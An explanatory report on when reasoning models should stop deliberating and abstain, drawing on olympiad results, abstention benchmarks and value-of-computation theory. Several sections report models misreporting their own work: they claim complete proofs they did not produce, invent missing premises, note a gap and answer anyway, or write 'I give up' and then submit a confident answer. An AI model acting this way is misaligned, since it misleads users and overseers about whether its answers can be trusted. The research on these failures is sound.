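# When a reasoning model should stop deliberating and admit it cannot solve a problem

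## What it means for a reasoning model to give up

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. When given a problem it cannot solve, it may guess, keep writing until it hits a limit, or stop and write that it has no answer. Researchers call this last outcome abstention. For example, an experimental OpenAI model solved five problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, and returned "no answer" on the sixth.

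According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the model worked under the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours, three problems in each, and no internet or software tools. Three former medallists graded its proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, and the model's 35 out of 42 was the minimum for a gold medal. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The students struggled with it too. Only six of the 630 got full marks, as the blogger Simon Willison noted, and just 55 others scored any points.

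The model took a long time to make this honest admission. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three researchers behind the model, recalled in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the team "threw a lot of compute at problem six". Remarks such as "Seems hard" appeared repeatedly in the model's text as it worked. Hsu found it "kind of disappointing" that so much effort ended in a two-word admission, but she preferred that to an invented proof.

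Google DeepMind's system, Gemini Deep Think, solved the same five problems and got the sixth wrong. DeepMind's Junehyuk Jung explained in *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad* that it had started from a false hypothesis about the answer and never recovered. Both companies finished on 35 points, all from the first five problems, so Gemini's wrong answer and OpenAI's "no answer" both scored zero, although the difference would have mattered to anyone who needed the solution.

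The Week's *Deep thoughts* quotes one of that year's student gold medallists as "a bit scared" at the thought of AI solving Problem 6. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote solved all six problems at the new olympiad, scoring a perfect 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Systems now get stuck on harder problems, but they still have to stop at some point.

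### Tokens, budgets and rewards

The intermediate steps form the model's chain of thought, which it produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Providers charge by the token. A reasoning budget is the most that a model may use on a single problem, measured in tokens, minutes or money. Sonya Huang, who interviewed the OpenAI team for Sequoia Capital, said budgets grew from roughly a tenth of a minute to a hundred minutes in about a year. Giving up on a hopeless attempt saves little if the attempt would last a tenth of a minute, but it saves time and money if the attempt would last a hundred minutes or, as some now do, days.

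Reasoning models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of this scheme, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for an incorrect one, and none for intermediate steps. If the model also earns 0 for admitting that it cannot solve a problem, it loses no reward by guessing and will sometimes guess correctly.

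This scheme does not suit Olympiad proofs well, because a proof has no single number for a program to check. The OpenAI team stressed its progress on such hard-to-verify tasks but gave few details of the training, so it is unclear what led the model to give "no answer". Alex Wei, who did most of the work, told Scientific American only that the model's ability to recognize what it did not know was among the early signs of progress.

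### Having the answer and having no prospect of one

A model should stop reasoning when it has the answer or when it has no prospect of finding one. Suppose a user asks for 24 divided by 2. The model writes 12, then checks it by multiplication, then checks it again by repeated subtraction. It should have stopped at 12, because it already had the answer. The OpenAI model should also have stopped sooner on problem 6, but there it had no answer to give. This report is about cases like problem 6, where a model should stop because it has no prospect of finding an answer.

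The distinction matters because a model that stops too soon with an answer may deliver a wrong one, while a model that stops too soon without an answer misses a solution it would have found. The two cases also call for different evidence. If the chain of thought already contains an answer, the decision depends on whether more checking would change it. Otherwise, it depends on a prediction of whether the model would find a correct answer if it continued.

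In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because a hopeless chain often contains a bad candidate answer, and text that has settled on a bad answer can look finished. As Davidov and colleagues point out, a model may also revise a correct intermediate answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, so the decision to abstain should depend on whether the final answer will be correct.

### Three kinds of failure

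In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach 24. This is easy with 1, 1, 4 and 6 but impossible with 1, 1, 1 and 1, since no combination exceeds 4. The impossible version is an unanswerable question, meaning one that nobody could answer as posed. So is a question with a missing premise, such as one that asks how long a train takes at 80 kilometres an hour without giving the distance.

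Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, built a collection of unsolvable problems alongside solvable ones. For the Game of 24, they kept number sets for which an exhaustive search found no solution. For mazes, they placed an obstacle at a junction that every valid route had to pass through. The right response to an unsolvable problem is to say that it has no answer and show why. A stronger model or a larger budget won't help, because the user needs to fix the question. A correct verdict of "impossible" is a full answer and about as valuable as a solution.

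An out-of-reach problem has an answer, but the model working on it will not find it within its budget. Noam Brown, the third member of the OpenAI team, described one to Sequoia Capital. A Stanford mathematician had been sending the same research problem for about a year to see whether each new reasoning model could solve it, and each time the output was wrong. The olympiad model could not solve it either, but its output acknowledged this. That was the right response, and the earlier it comes the better, because the user can then take the problem to a person or a stronger model. Calling such a problem impossible would be false and might stop the user from looking further.

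Whether a problem is out of reach depends on the model as well as the problem. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, a maker of coding tools, ran eight models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and kept each model's best attempt at each problem. On the sixth problem, GPT-5.6 Sol earned all seven points and GLM 5.2 earned none.

Other problems could be solved with a larger budget. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on thinking, too few for a typical olympiad problem, according to Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025*. Researchers therefore split the work into separate passes for drafting, improving and verifying a proof, and the same model solved five of the six problems from 2025. Giving up when the first budget ran out would have been a mistake. In such cases, the model should continue if it can. If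 the limit is fixed, it should return its partial results and report that a larger budget might help.

More room to reason does not always help. On problem 6, the staged procedure produced only the trivial bound of 4048 tiles, nearly twice the true minimum of 2112.

All of these failures can look the same while they are happening, with a long chain of thought and no good answer at the end. Peng and colleagues argue that models often mistake an unsolvable problem for a difficult one. They made contradictory versions of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest with numerical answers. Gemini 3 solved 95 percent of the sound problems but flagged only 21 percent of the contradictory ones. On the Game of 24, it scored 94 percent both at solving the solvable problems and at flagging the unsolvable ones. Part of the gap on the contest problems may come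 from the test, since a language model planted the contradictions and some may be subtle, though the researchers checked the final test set by hand. Either way, a model that is good at solving problems is not necessarily good at noticing when one is broken.

Their training method uses one label for problems that are unsolvable in themselves and another for problems that exceed the model's capacity, but it has no label for problems the model would solve with more tokens. The omission is understandable, because an exhaustive search can prove that a maze has no exit, but often the only way to find out whether more time would help is to let the model keep working.

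### How an attempt can end

From the user's side, the possible endings run roughly in this order, best first:

1. a correct answer
2. early abstention, made before the model has spent most of its budget
3. late abstention
4. an exhausted budget with nothing returned
5. a wrong answer

Davidov and colleagues identify two harms of failed reasoning, which are giving users incorrect answers and wasting computation. These harms explain most of the order. Early abstention largely avoids both, while late abstention wastes computation but doesn't mislead anyone. Exhausting the budget wastes as much computation as late abstention and is less informative, because the user gets no response and can't tell whether the model was one step from a proof or going in circles.

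A wrong answer does both kinds of harm, and someone also has to work out that it is wrong. Brown told Sequoia Capital that professors who valued reasoning models had one regular complaint: when a model did not know the answer, it produced a convincing wrong one, and they had to search it for an error such as a flipped inequality. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research-level problems for AI systems, faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. It paid expert graders, who met for two days at Harvard to judge the answers to ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that some attempts cost almost $1,000 and ended in a wrong answer.

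Whether a wrong answer ranks below no response can depend on how long the answer takes to check. If the task is a small program and the user has a good set of tests, a wrong answer takes seconds to reject and may contain useful code, so it can be better than no response. If checking takes an expert two days, no response is better.

Early abstention also deserves its high rank only if the model really cannot solve the problem. The organisers of First Proof found that a basic language model, given an unsolved problem, will either say that it is too hard or make up a solution. Developers therefore add other models that check its work and push it to continue. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, itself a combination of several models, got four or five of the ten problems right. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which used the same ChatGPT model but could consult a "council" of other models when stuck,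 got six or seven. So a system with more help could solve some problems on which a model had got stuck.

The longer a model waits to abstain, the more evidence it has about whether it can solve the problem, but the less computation it can save. A model that abstains right after reading the question uses almost no computation, but Davidov and colleagues note that the question alone often gives little indication of which path the reasoning will take or where it might fail. After a complete attempt, the model has the most evidence but no computation left to save.

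### Selective accuracy and over-abstention

Selective accuracy measures the share of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer. Over-abstention is giving up on problems the model would have solved. To see how caution affects both, we can compare three levels of caution on ten questions, of which a model would get six right and four wrong if it answered them all.

| Behaviour | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Solvable problems given up |
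|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0 |
| Gives up on four | 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 1 |
| Gives up on eight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 4 |

The last row has perfect selective accuracy but is of little use unless someone else can take over the eight abandoned questions. An abstention's fallback value is what it is worth to the user. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and each abstention *r*, ignoring the time and compute spent on reasoning, then giving up on four questions yields 5 + 4*r*. This beats the 6 from answering everything if *r* exceeds a quarter. Giving up on eight yields 2 + 8*r*, which beats giving up on four only if *r* exceeds three quarters. If wrong answers do harm and therefore score below zero, both thresholds fall. Formal stopping rules make the same kind of comparison while the model is still reasoning.

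The same arithmetic applies to published figures. Davidov and colleagues tested a stopping method on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, using a small Qwen model that gets 43 percent of them right when it answers them all. At the cautious end of their range, the model abstains on 90 percent of problems and its selective accuracy reaches 91 percent. Out of a hundred problems, it therefore answers ten and gets about nine right, compared with 43 when it answers everything. The method loses about 34 correct answers to avoid nearly all the wrong ones. That may be a good result if an expert can take the remaining problems, but it is a poor one if nobody can.

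Over-abstention, where a model gives up on a problem it would have solved, is also easy to miss in ordinary use. The user sees only the model's admission that it can't solve the problem, and nobody finds out otherwise unless someone has the model finish the attempt. A wrong answer, by contrast, can come to light when somebody relies on it.

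## How long reasoning fails, and what models do when it does

The most widely tested models rarely declined to answer when they should have answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on a mix of questions that should be answered and questions that should not. When a model declined to answer, it was usually right to do so. The far more common error was giving a definite answer to a question that had none. On problems that do have answers, other researchers found that failed attempts ran longer than successful ones and mostly ended in a wrong answer.

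### Unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer. Others leave out a fact that the answer depends on, as when an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in standard test problems. A separate language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88 percent of the time.

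Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they came from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were on average 24 percent worse at abstaining. They were worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised, although s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems than Qwen did. When a problem lacked a number, the reasoning models often made one up and carried on.

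The training reward may be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested copies of a model called Tülu 3 that were released after each stage of its training. The model got worse at abstaining after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers affects how a model handles questions that have none.

They also tested whether longer reasoning helps a model abstain. They cut off s1.1's chain of thought after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made the model write its final answer. With more tokens, s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems. Its abstention rate stayed flat on grade-school problems with the context deleted, and fell on a collection of word problems that other researchers had made unanswerable. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed the same pattern. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, where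 the researchers could only change a "reasoning effort" setting without seeing what it did. Because they set the cut-offs for s1.1 themselves, that result is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the longest cut-off was only an eighth of the 32,768 tokens that proved too few for a typical olympiad problem.

Reasoning models can produce very long responses to flawed questions when nobody cuts them off. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* that a missing premise made responses two to four times as long as those to well-posed questions. In much of the extra text, the models went over the question again or guessed what the user had meant. Models without reasoning training wrote short responses and quickly identified the missing premise.

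Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked at what these responses contain. They sampled 1,000 flawed mathematics problems. In one, the model had to find the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without a definition of ⊗. They told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. They limited each response to 10,000 tokens.

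Some responses to the ⊗ problem pointed out that the operation was undefined and stopped. Others returned repeatedly to the problem's wording, with guesses such as that ⊗ might be associative, until the tokens ran out. The researchers call this "cognitive fixation". In a third group, which they call hallucinated answers, the model invented the missing detail and calculated a result from it. The table gives the five models' abstention rates and average response lengths on flawed problems from this collection.

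| Model | Abstained on flawed problems | Tokens on flawed problems | Tokens on sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 5,088 | 3,446 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 4,878 | 3,169 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 3,820 | 2,671 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 4,411 | 4,245 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 3,713 | 3,768 |

The three DeepSeek models wrote about 50 percent more on flawed problems than on sound ones. The two Qwen3 models wrote about the same amount on both, but still failed to abstain on roughly half of the flawed ones. Excess length therefore often accompanies failure to abstain, but models also fail to abstain without it. The type of problem also matters. Qwen3-14B abstained 82 percent of the time on simpler word problems.

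### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models often note in their chain of thought that a question is missing information, then answer it anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) named and measured this pattern in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used a language model to check each chain for signs that the reasoning had identified the missing information, and compared this method with human annotation. The closed and open models they tested abstained on 18.6 to 41.4 percent of underspecified questions.

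They then trained two open models on such questions with ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking went from abstaining on 21.1 percent of them to 63.6 percent, but its chains identified the missing information in 77.8 percent. A 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1 rose from 18.6 to 52.7 percent, and its chains identified the missing information in 64.7 percent. If every abstention followed a detection, nearly one detection in five still ended in an answer. On the same assumption, most of the remaining failures were on questions where the chain never identified the missing information, so training these two models to abstain whenever they detect it would fix less than half of the failures. Gu and colleagues propose training a model to judge whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it.

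Liu and colleagues looked for the same thing by interrupting chains partway through and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that ended in cognitive fixation, the model correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. Models could often explain the flaw in the question too, but the researchers had asked them why it was unanswerable, which told them that it was. The models' internal activations also carried information about whether the question had an answer.

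People handle such questions more efficiently than reasoning models do. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) recruited 126 people online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions from a pool of 24, half of them school mathematics and half common sense. They marked each question as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed the solution or explained what was missing. They spent about the same time on answerable and unanswerable questions. They identified the unanswerable ones more often than chance, but did better on the answerable ones.

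The researchers gave reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions from the same benchmarks, and all of the models abstained less reliably than the people did. The models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, with an estimated 85 percent probability that they wrote more. The four models that the team later retrained averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. Yet the models needed at most about a quarter of the chain to identify the missing information. The chat versions of the models abstained better and showed no clear difference in length between the two kinds of question, which suggests that the reasoning training was responsible.

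The comparison between people and models is somewhat uneven. The participants had seen examples of both kinds of question and had a button for each, while the models had to write out an abstention themselves. But the models' prompt warned them that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as possible if it was. Response time is also only a rough measure of how much someone has thought, as Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge.

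A rule that stopped a model when its chain first mentioned a gap would cause over-abstention, because reasoning models also express doubts about questions they can answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when their judge read the chains as well as the final answers, it detected more expressions of uncertainty but also wrongly counted more responses to sound questions as abstentions. This was especially true of s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

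### Out-of-reach problems

When a problem has an answer that the model can't find, there is no missing premise to point to, so the evidence that the attempt is failing has to come from the attempt itself. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) studied such attempts using 594 puzzles from a weekly challenge on the American radio network NPR. The puzzles require wordplay and general knowledge. Hundreds of listeners typically solve each one, and solutions are easy to check. OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 61 percent, while DeepSeek R1 solved 36 percent.

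R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the puzzles, nearly a quarter, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 18. R1 could give up in its chain of thought and still submit an answer. One puzzle asks for an eight-letter word of three syllables, with the letter "i" in each syllable but no "i" sound, and the answer is "daiquiri". Near the end of its chain, R1 wrote that it would have to "give up and say I don't know", but that it needed to provide an answer. It submitted "queueing" with a doubtful account of the pronunciation and conceded that the answer was a stretch. On another puzzle it wrote "No. I give up" and then presented the pair "penne" and "penné", which appears nowhere in its chain, with a confident explanation. The prompt contained only the puzzle, so the idea that R1 had to answer probably came from its training.

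On 50 puzzles, R1 was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. On the two worst, this happened in five attempts out of ten. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens, two attempts in ten at each of those two puzzles still did not finish.

One puzzle that was hard for every model required a square of six-letter words that can be read across and down. In six of ten responses, R1 wrote that the problem could not be solved in a reasonable time without computational tools, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did so in eight of ten. This is close to a useful admission, because the user learns what might work instead. A solution does exist, but o1 wrote that there was none and invited the reader to confirm this with word-square software.

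Wu and colleagues also found that Gemini's accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 tokens of reasoning and R1's somewhat later, but well before 20,000. Beyond a certain length, the models stopped producing new candidate answers and repeated old ones. *LongReasonArena* (2025), a benchmark for long reasoning, describes the same behaviour. Failed chains were significantly longer than successful ones, and in much of the extra text the model switched between wrong answers or returned to ones it had already rejected.

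These loops often start early. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined failures by four reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. In 89 percent of the errors, the model committed to something wrong near the start and built the rest of the chain on it. This may be why a new attempt can succeed where a longer one does not. When Wu and colleagues allowed R1 ten attempts at each radio puzzle, it matched o1's accuracy. R1 may therefore have been able to solve some of the puzzles it gave up on, and restarting could have been better than continuing or abstaining.

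A model's failure is harder to spot in a proof than in a puzzle. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each. Experts graded the proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 scored below 5 percent. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have. The notable exceptions in the 264 attempts were two by OpenAI's o3, which conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution to the second problem.

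The prompt asked for complete proofs, which may have discouraged models from admitting failure. But the graders also noticed habits that seemed to come from training on problems with a checkable final answer. Many models boxed a final answer even when the problem only asked for a proof. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, then boxed 2 as its final answer. Within a few months, OpenAI's experimental model returned "no answer" on problem 6 of the international contest, so training a model to write proofs does not inevitably make it bluff.

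### Less effort on the hardest puzzles

Failed reasoning does not always run long, so a developer cannot rely on length as a warning sign. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. The models had 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and DeepSeek R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens.

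As the puzzles grew, the chains of thought at first got longer and accuracy gradually fell. Near the size at which accuracy reached zero, the chains started to get shorter, even though the models had most of their budget left. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On the largest puzzles, Claude often settled on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of its reasoning on it. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help them solve larger puzzles.

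In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Alex Lawsen objected that the experiment itself had caused much of the apparent collapse, partly because models had to write out very long lists of moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token budget has room for about 12 disks. This limit can't explain the results on its own, because most models failed before they reached nine disks, as Lawsen concedes there, and the list for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's revised argument is that models cut long lists short before they have to. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

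Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry out thousands of steps without a mistake, as the original test required.

The other main objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river with restrictions on who may be left together. For the larger versions, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero, which is a serious flaw in a test of reasoning. But Lawsen doesn't report how many responses said so, and the impossible versions can't explain the whole collapse, because Claude was already failing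 with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The decline in effort is therefore real, but its cause is uncertain. It might come from a poor estimate of how much room is left, a learned preference for shorter output, or something closer to giving up. Whatever the cause, the shorter chain helps the user only if the model also admits that it has not solved the puzzle. A system that looked only for unusually long chains would miss these failures.

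### Whether length causes failure

Except on such extreme puzzles, wrong chains tend to be longer than right ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found this for Qwen3-8B on three datasets. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that in many experiments accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls. Longer chains may be wrong more often because long reasoning introduces mistakes, or because hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers.

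Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, located the peak, which they call the critical length, for 15 models on ten tasks. It depends on both the model and the task, and above all on how many steps the task requires. For example, to find out whether a string of bits such as 00110 contains an even number of ones, a solver can read the digits in order and keep track of whether the count so far is even or odd, which takes one step per digit. The critical length correlated strongly with the number of steps (0.80 on average), but only weakly with the number of different states the solver had to distinguish, such as "even" and "odd" (0.23).

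Lee and colleagues could predict the critical length of new problems fairly well. When they kept only answers close to the predicted length, accuracy rose for most models, from 94.3 to 97.0 percent for DeepSeek R1. But they did not control the length of the answers, so harder examples within a task could account for part of the fall in accuracy beyond the peak.

To control for question difficulty, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared attempts at the same question in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 chains for each competition mathematics or graduate-level science question from ten reasoning models. For most models, shorter chains were more likely to be correct, most clearly on harder mathematics questions.

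Length turned out to be a stand-in for how much of a chain was spent on abandoned attempts. Feng and colleagues had a language model map each chain as a set of branches, then calculated the share of steps in branches the reasoning model had abandoned. This share predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did. When the researchers removed the failed branches from chains that had led to wrong answers and had the reasoning model continue from the edited text, it was right substantially more often. An abandoned attempt stays in the text that the model reads as it goes on, and it seems to make the same mistake more likely in later steps. So abandoned attempts do cause failures, and longer chains tend to contain more of them.

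This conclusion applies to problems that a model can sometimes solve. Feng and colleagues left out questions on which all 16 chains were wrong, because there were no correct chains to compare. Lee and colleagues excluded a model's results on any task where it did little better than random guessing. Both analyses therefore leave out most problems that the model cannot solve.

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics questions by how often three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered them correctly. Reasoning length mattered mainly for questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On these, accuracy was highest when the reasoning chain was as long as the average correct chain or slightly shorter. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length.

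He and colleagues also used training to change the length of the reasoning. Rewarding the smallest model for brevity shortened its chains at every level of difficulty. Accuracy barely changed on the hardest questions, and it improved on some that the model had been getting right a quarter to half of the time. Rewarding length made the chains longer, but later in training the extra text was accompanied by more repetition. For out-of-reach problems, then, difficulty explains failure better than length does. A long chain on these problems is mostly wasted effort, and shortening it loses few correct answers. On borderline problems, the dead ends in a long chain also reduce accuracy. These were small models, and a problem that is out of reach for them may be borderline for a stronger one.

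An attempt can also be slow because of bad luck. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason without writing text. Such a model starts with a set of numbers, its hidden state, and repeatedly applies the same calculation to it until the numbers settle, then converts the result into an answer. The researchers gave a model one puzzle, such as a Sudoku, and varied only the starting hidden state. On easy puzzles, similar starting states took a similar time, but on hard ones a tiny change could increase the time by orders of magnitude.

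The slow runs spent much of that time near saddle points, which are states that are easy to drift towards from some directions but have only a few directions leading away. When Lai and colleagues converted these states into answers, they got almost-correct solutions, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route that ended in a dead end. The runs eventually got away and reached the right answer, so stopping them for being slow would have lost a solution.

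Lai and colleagues also watched a small model learn to solve systems of equations. Early in training, it settled smoothly on the nearest answer, which was usually wrong. Once it had learned to move away from wrong answers, its runs became slower and more erratic. Some runs may therefore be long because the model can correct its mistakes. The researchers think their account applies to reasoning models in general, but their experiments used puzzles and hidden states. A written chain of thought has the added problem that earlier mistakes remain in the text.

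### Newer models

Most of these experiments used small open models or models from 2024 and 2025. Late-2026 models solve many of the problems those models failed, so the failure rates above are out of date for the newer models. However, models that solve more problems don't necessarily abstain when they should. The models that Gu and colleagues tested in 2026 did well on solvable questions but abstained on fewer than half of the underspecified ones.

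Kirichenko and colleagues found that whether more accurate models abstain more depends on the kind of question. More accurate models tended to abstain more on grade-school mathematics with the context deleted, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

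## Deciding when further thought is worth its cost

More reasoning is worthwhile only if it might change the model's final action. When a model is about to abstain, another thousand tokens can help only if they lead to an answer worth more than abstaining. Their net value is therefore the chance of that improvement times its size, minus the cost of the tokens. Statisticians and computer scientists worked out versions of this calculation long before reasoning models existed.

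### The value of computation

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a related problem in the 1940s. An inspector tests items from a batch of goods one at a time to decide whether the batch is faulty. After each test, the inspector updates a ratio that measures how strongly the results favour the batch being faulty over it being sound, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit. The inspector therefore needs fewer tests for a clear-cut batch than for a doubtful one.

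Wald's inspector pays for observations, but thinking also takes time and effort. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, credit the mathematician I. J. Good with bringing these into the theory of rational choice. In 1952, he distinguished reasoning that follows decision theory regardless of the time and effort required from reasoning that takes them into account. In 1968, he applied the idea to how far a game-playing program should search before it moves.

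Horvitz and colleagues defined the expected value of computation as how much more computing would change the expected value, minus the downsides of computing longer. Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She needs a ventilator quickly if she is in respiratory failure, but if she isn't, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A program calculates the probability of respiratory failure, and doctors should use the ventilator if that probability is above a threshold.

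The program starts with wide bounds on the probability and narrows them as it runs. On a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the bounds have narrowed to 0.5 and 0.9. Further computing would make the probability more precise but could not change the treatment, so it would have no benefit, and the delay may harm the patient. In tests, Horvitz and colleagues found that the probability could cross the threshold well before the calculation was complete. Their rule is to stop and act when no further amount of computing, long or short, would bring enough benefit to justify the delay.

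Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea a general form, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, apply to language models. Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason. For any computation:

value of computation = expected value of the best action afterwards − value of the best action now − cost of the computation

De Sabbata and colleagues built a training reward from this formula. The reward was the amount a chain of thought raised the model's probability of producing the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 146 tokens per question. A version trained on chains of any length that led to a correct answer averaged 215 tokens and was about as accurate.

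The trained models also wrote more on hard questions than on easy ones, where "hard" meant that the model got the question wrong when it answered without reasoning. The hard questions therefore include both those the model can solve by reasoning and those it will never solve, so the result doesn't show whether the models had learned to give up on questions they can't solve.

For a reasoning model, the possible actions are to submit its best answer or to abstain. The value of continuing is the expected reward from reasoning further, less the cost of doing so. The model should stop when this is no greater than the value of stopping now, which is the fallback value if it has no answer worth submitting. In symbols, let *A* be the value of stopping now, *c* the cost of the next step, and *W* the value of the best plan from here on. Then

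*W* = max(*A*, expected *W* after the next step − *c*)

and the model stops when *A* is at least as large as the other term. Because *W* appears on both sides, an exact calculation has to start at the end of the budget and work backwards. Davidov and colleagues apply a comparison of this kind at every token.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of being able to solve a problem. If it can, each block of 1,000 tokens produces the solution with probability 0.2, and the model recognises the solution when it appears. A solution scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and each block used subtracts 0.02.

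Every failed block is evidence that the problem is out of reach. If the model can solve it, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 0.8^*n*. If it cannot, *n* failures are certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model can solve the problem after *n* failed blocks is

*p* = 0.6 × 0.8^*n* / (0.6 × 0.8^*n* + 0.4)

As in Wald's tests, each observation multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Each failed block of reasoning multiplies the odds that the model can solve the problem by 0.8. If *p* is the current probability that it can, the next block succeeds with probability 0.2*p*. Each block carries a penalty of 0.02 and a solution is worth 1, so continuing is worthwhile as long as *p* is above 0.1.

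| Failed blocks | Chance the model can solve the problem | Chance the next block succeeds | Value of the next block, less its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 12.0% | +0.100 |
| 4 | 38.1% | 7.6% | +0.056 |
| 8 | 20.1% | 4.0% | +0.020 |
| 11 | 11.4% | 2.3% | +0.003 |
| 12 | 9.3% | 1.9% | −0.001 |

The model should therefore stop after 12 failed blocks. Looking one block ahead is enough here because each failure makes success in the next block less likely. Once the next block is not worth running, no later block is either, so no series of blocks is worth running.

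With this rule, the model solves 56 percent of such problems, uses 7.6 blocks on average, and scores 0.41 per problem after a deduction for the blocks used. If it instead continued to a fixed limit of 32 blocks, it would solve 60 percent, but it would use 15.8 blocks on average and score only 0.28. Most of the extra tokens would go to problems it could never solve.

The rule also makes the model give up on about 7 percent of the problems it could have solved. When the model abstains, there is still a 9 percent chance that it would have solved the problem with more work.

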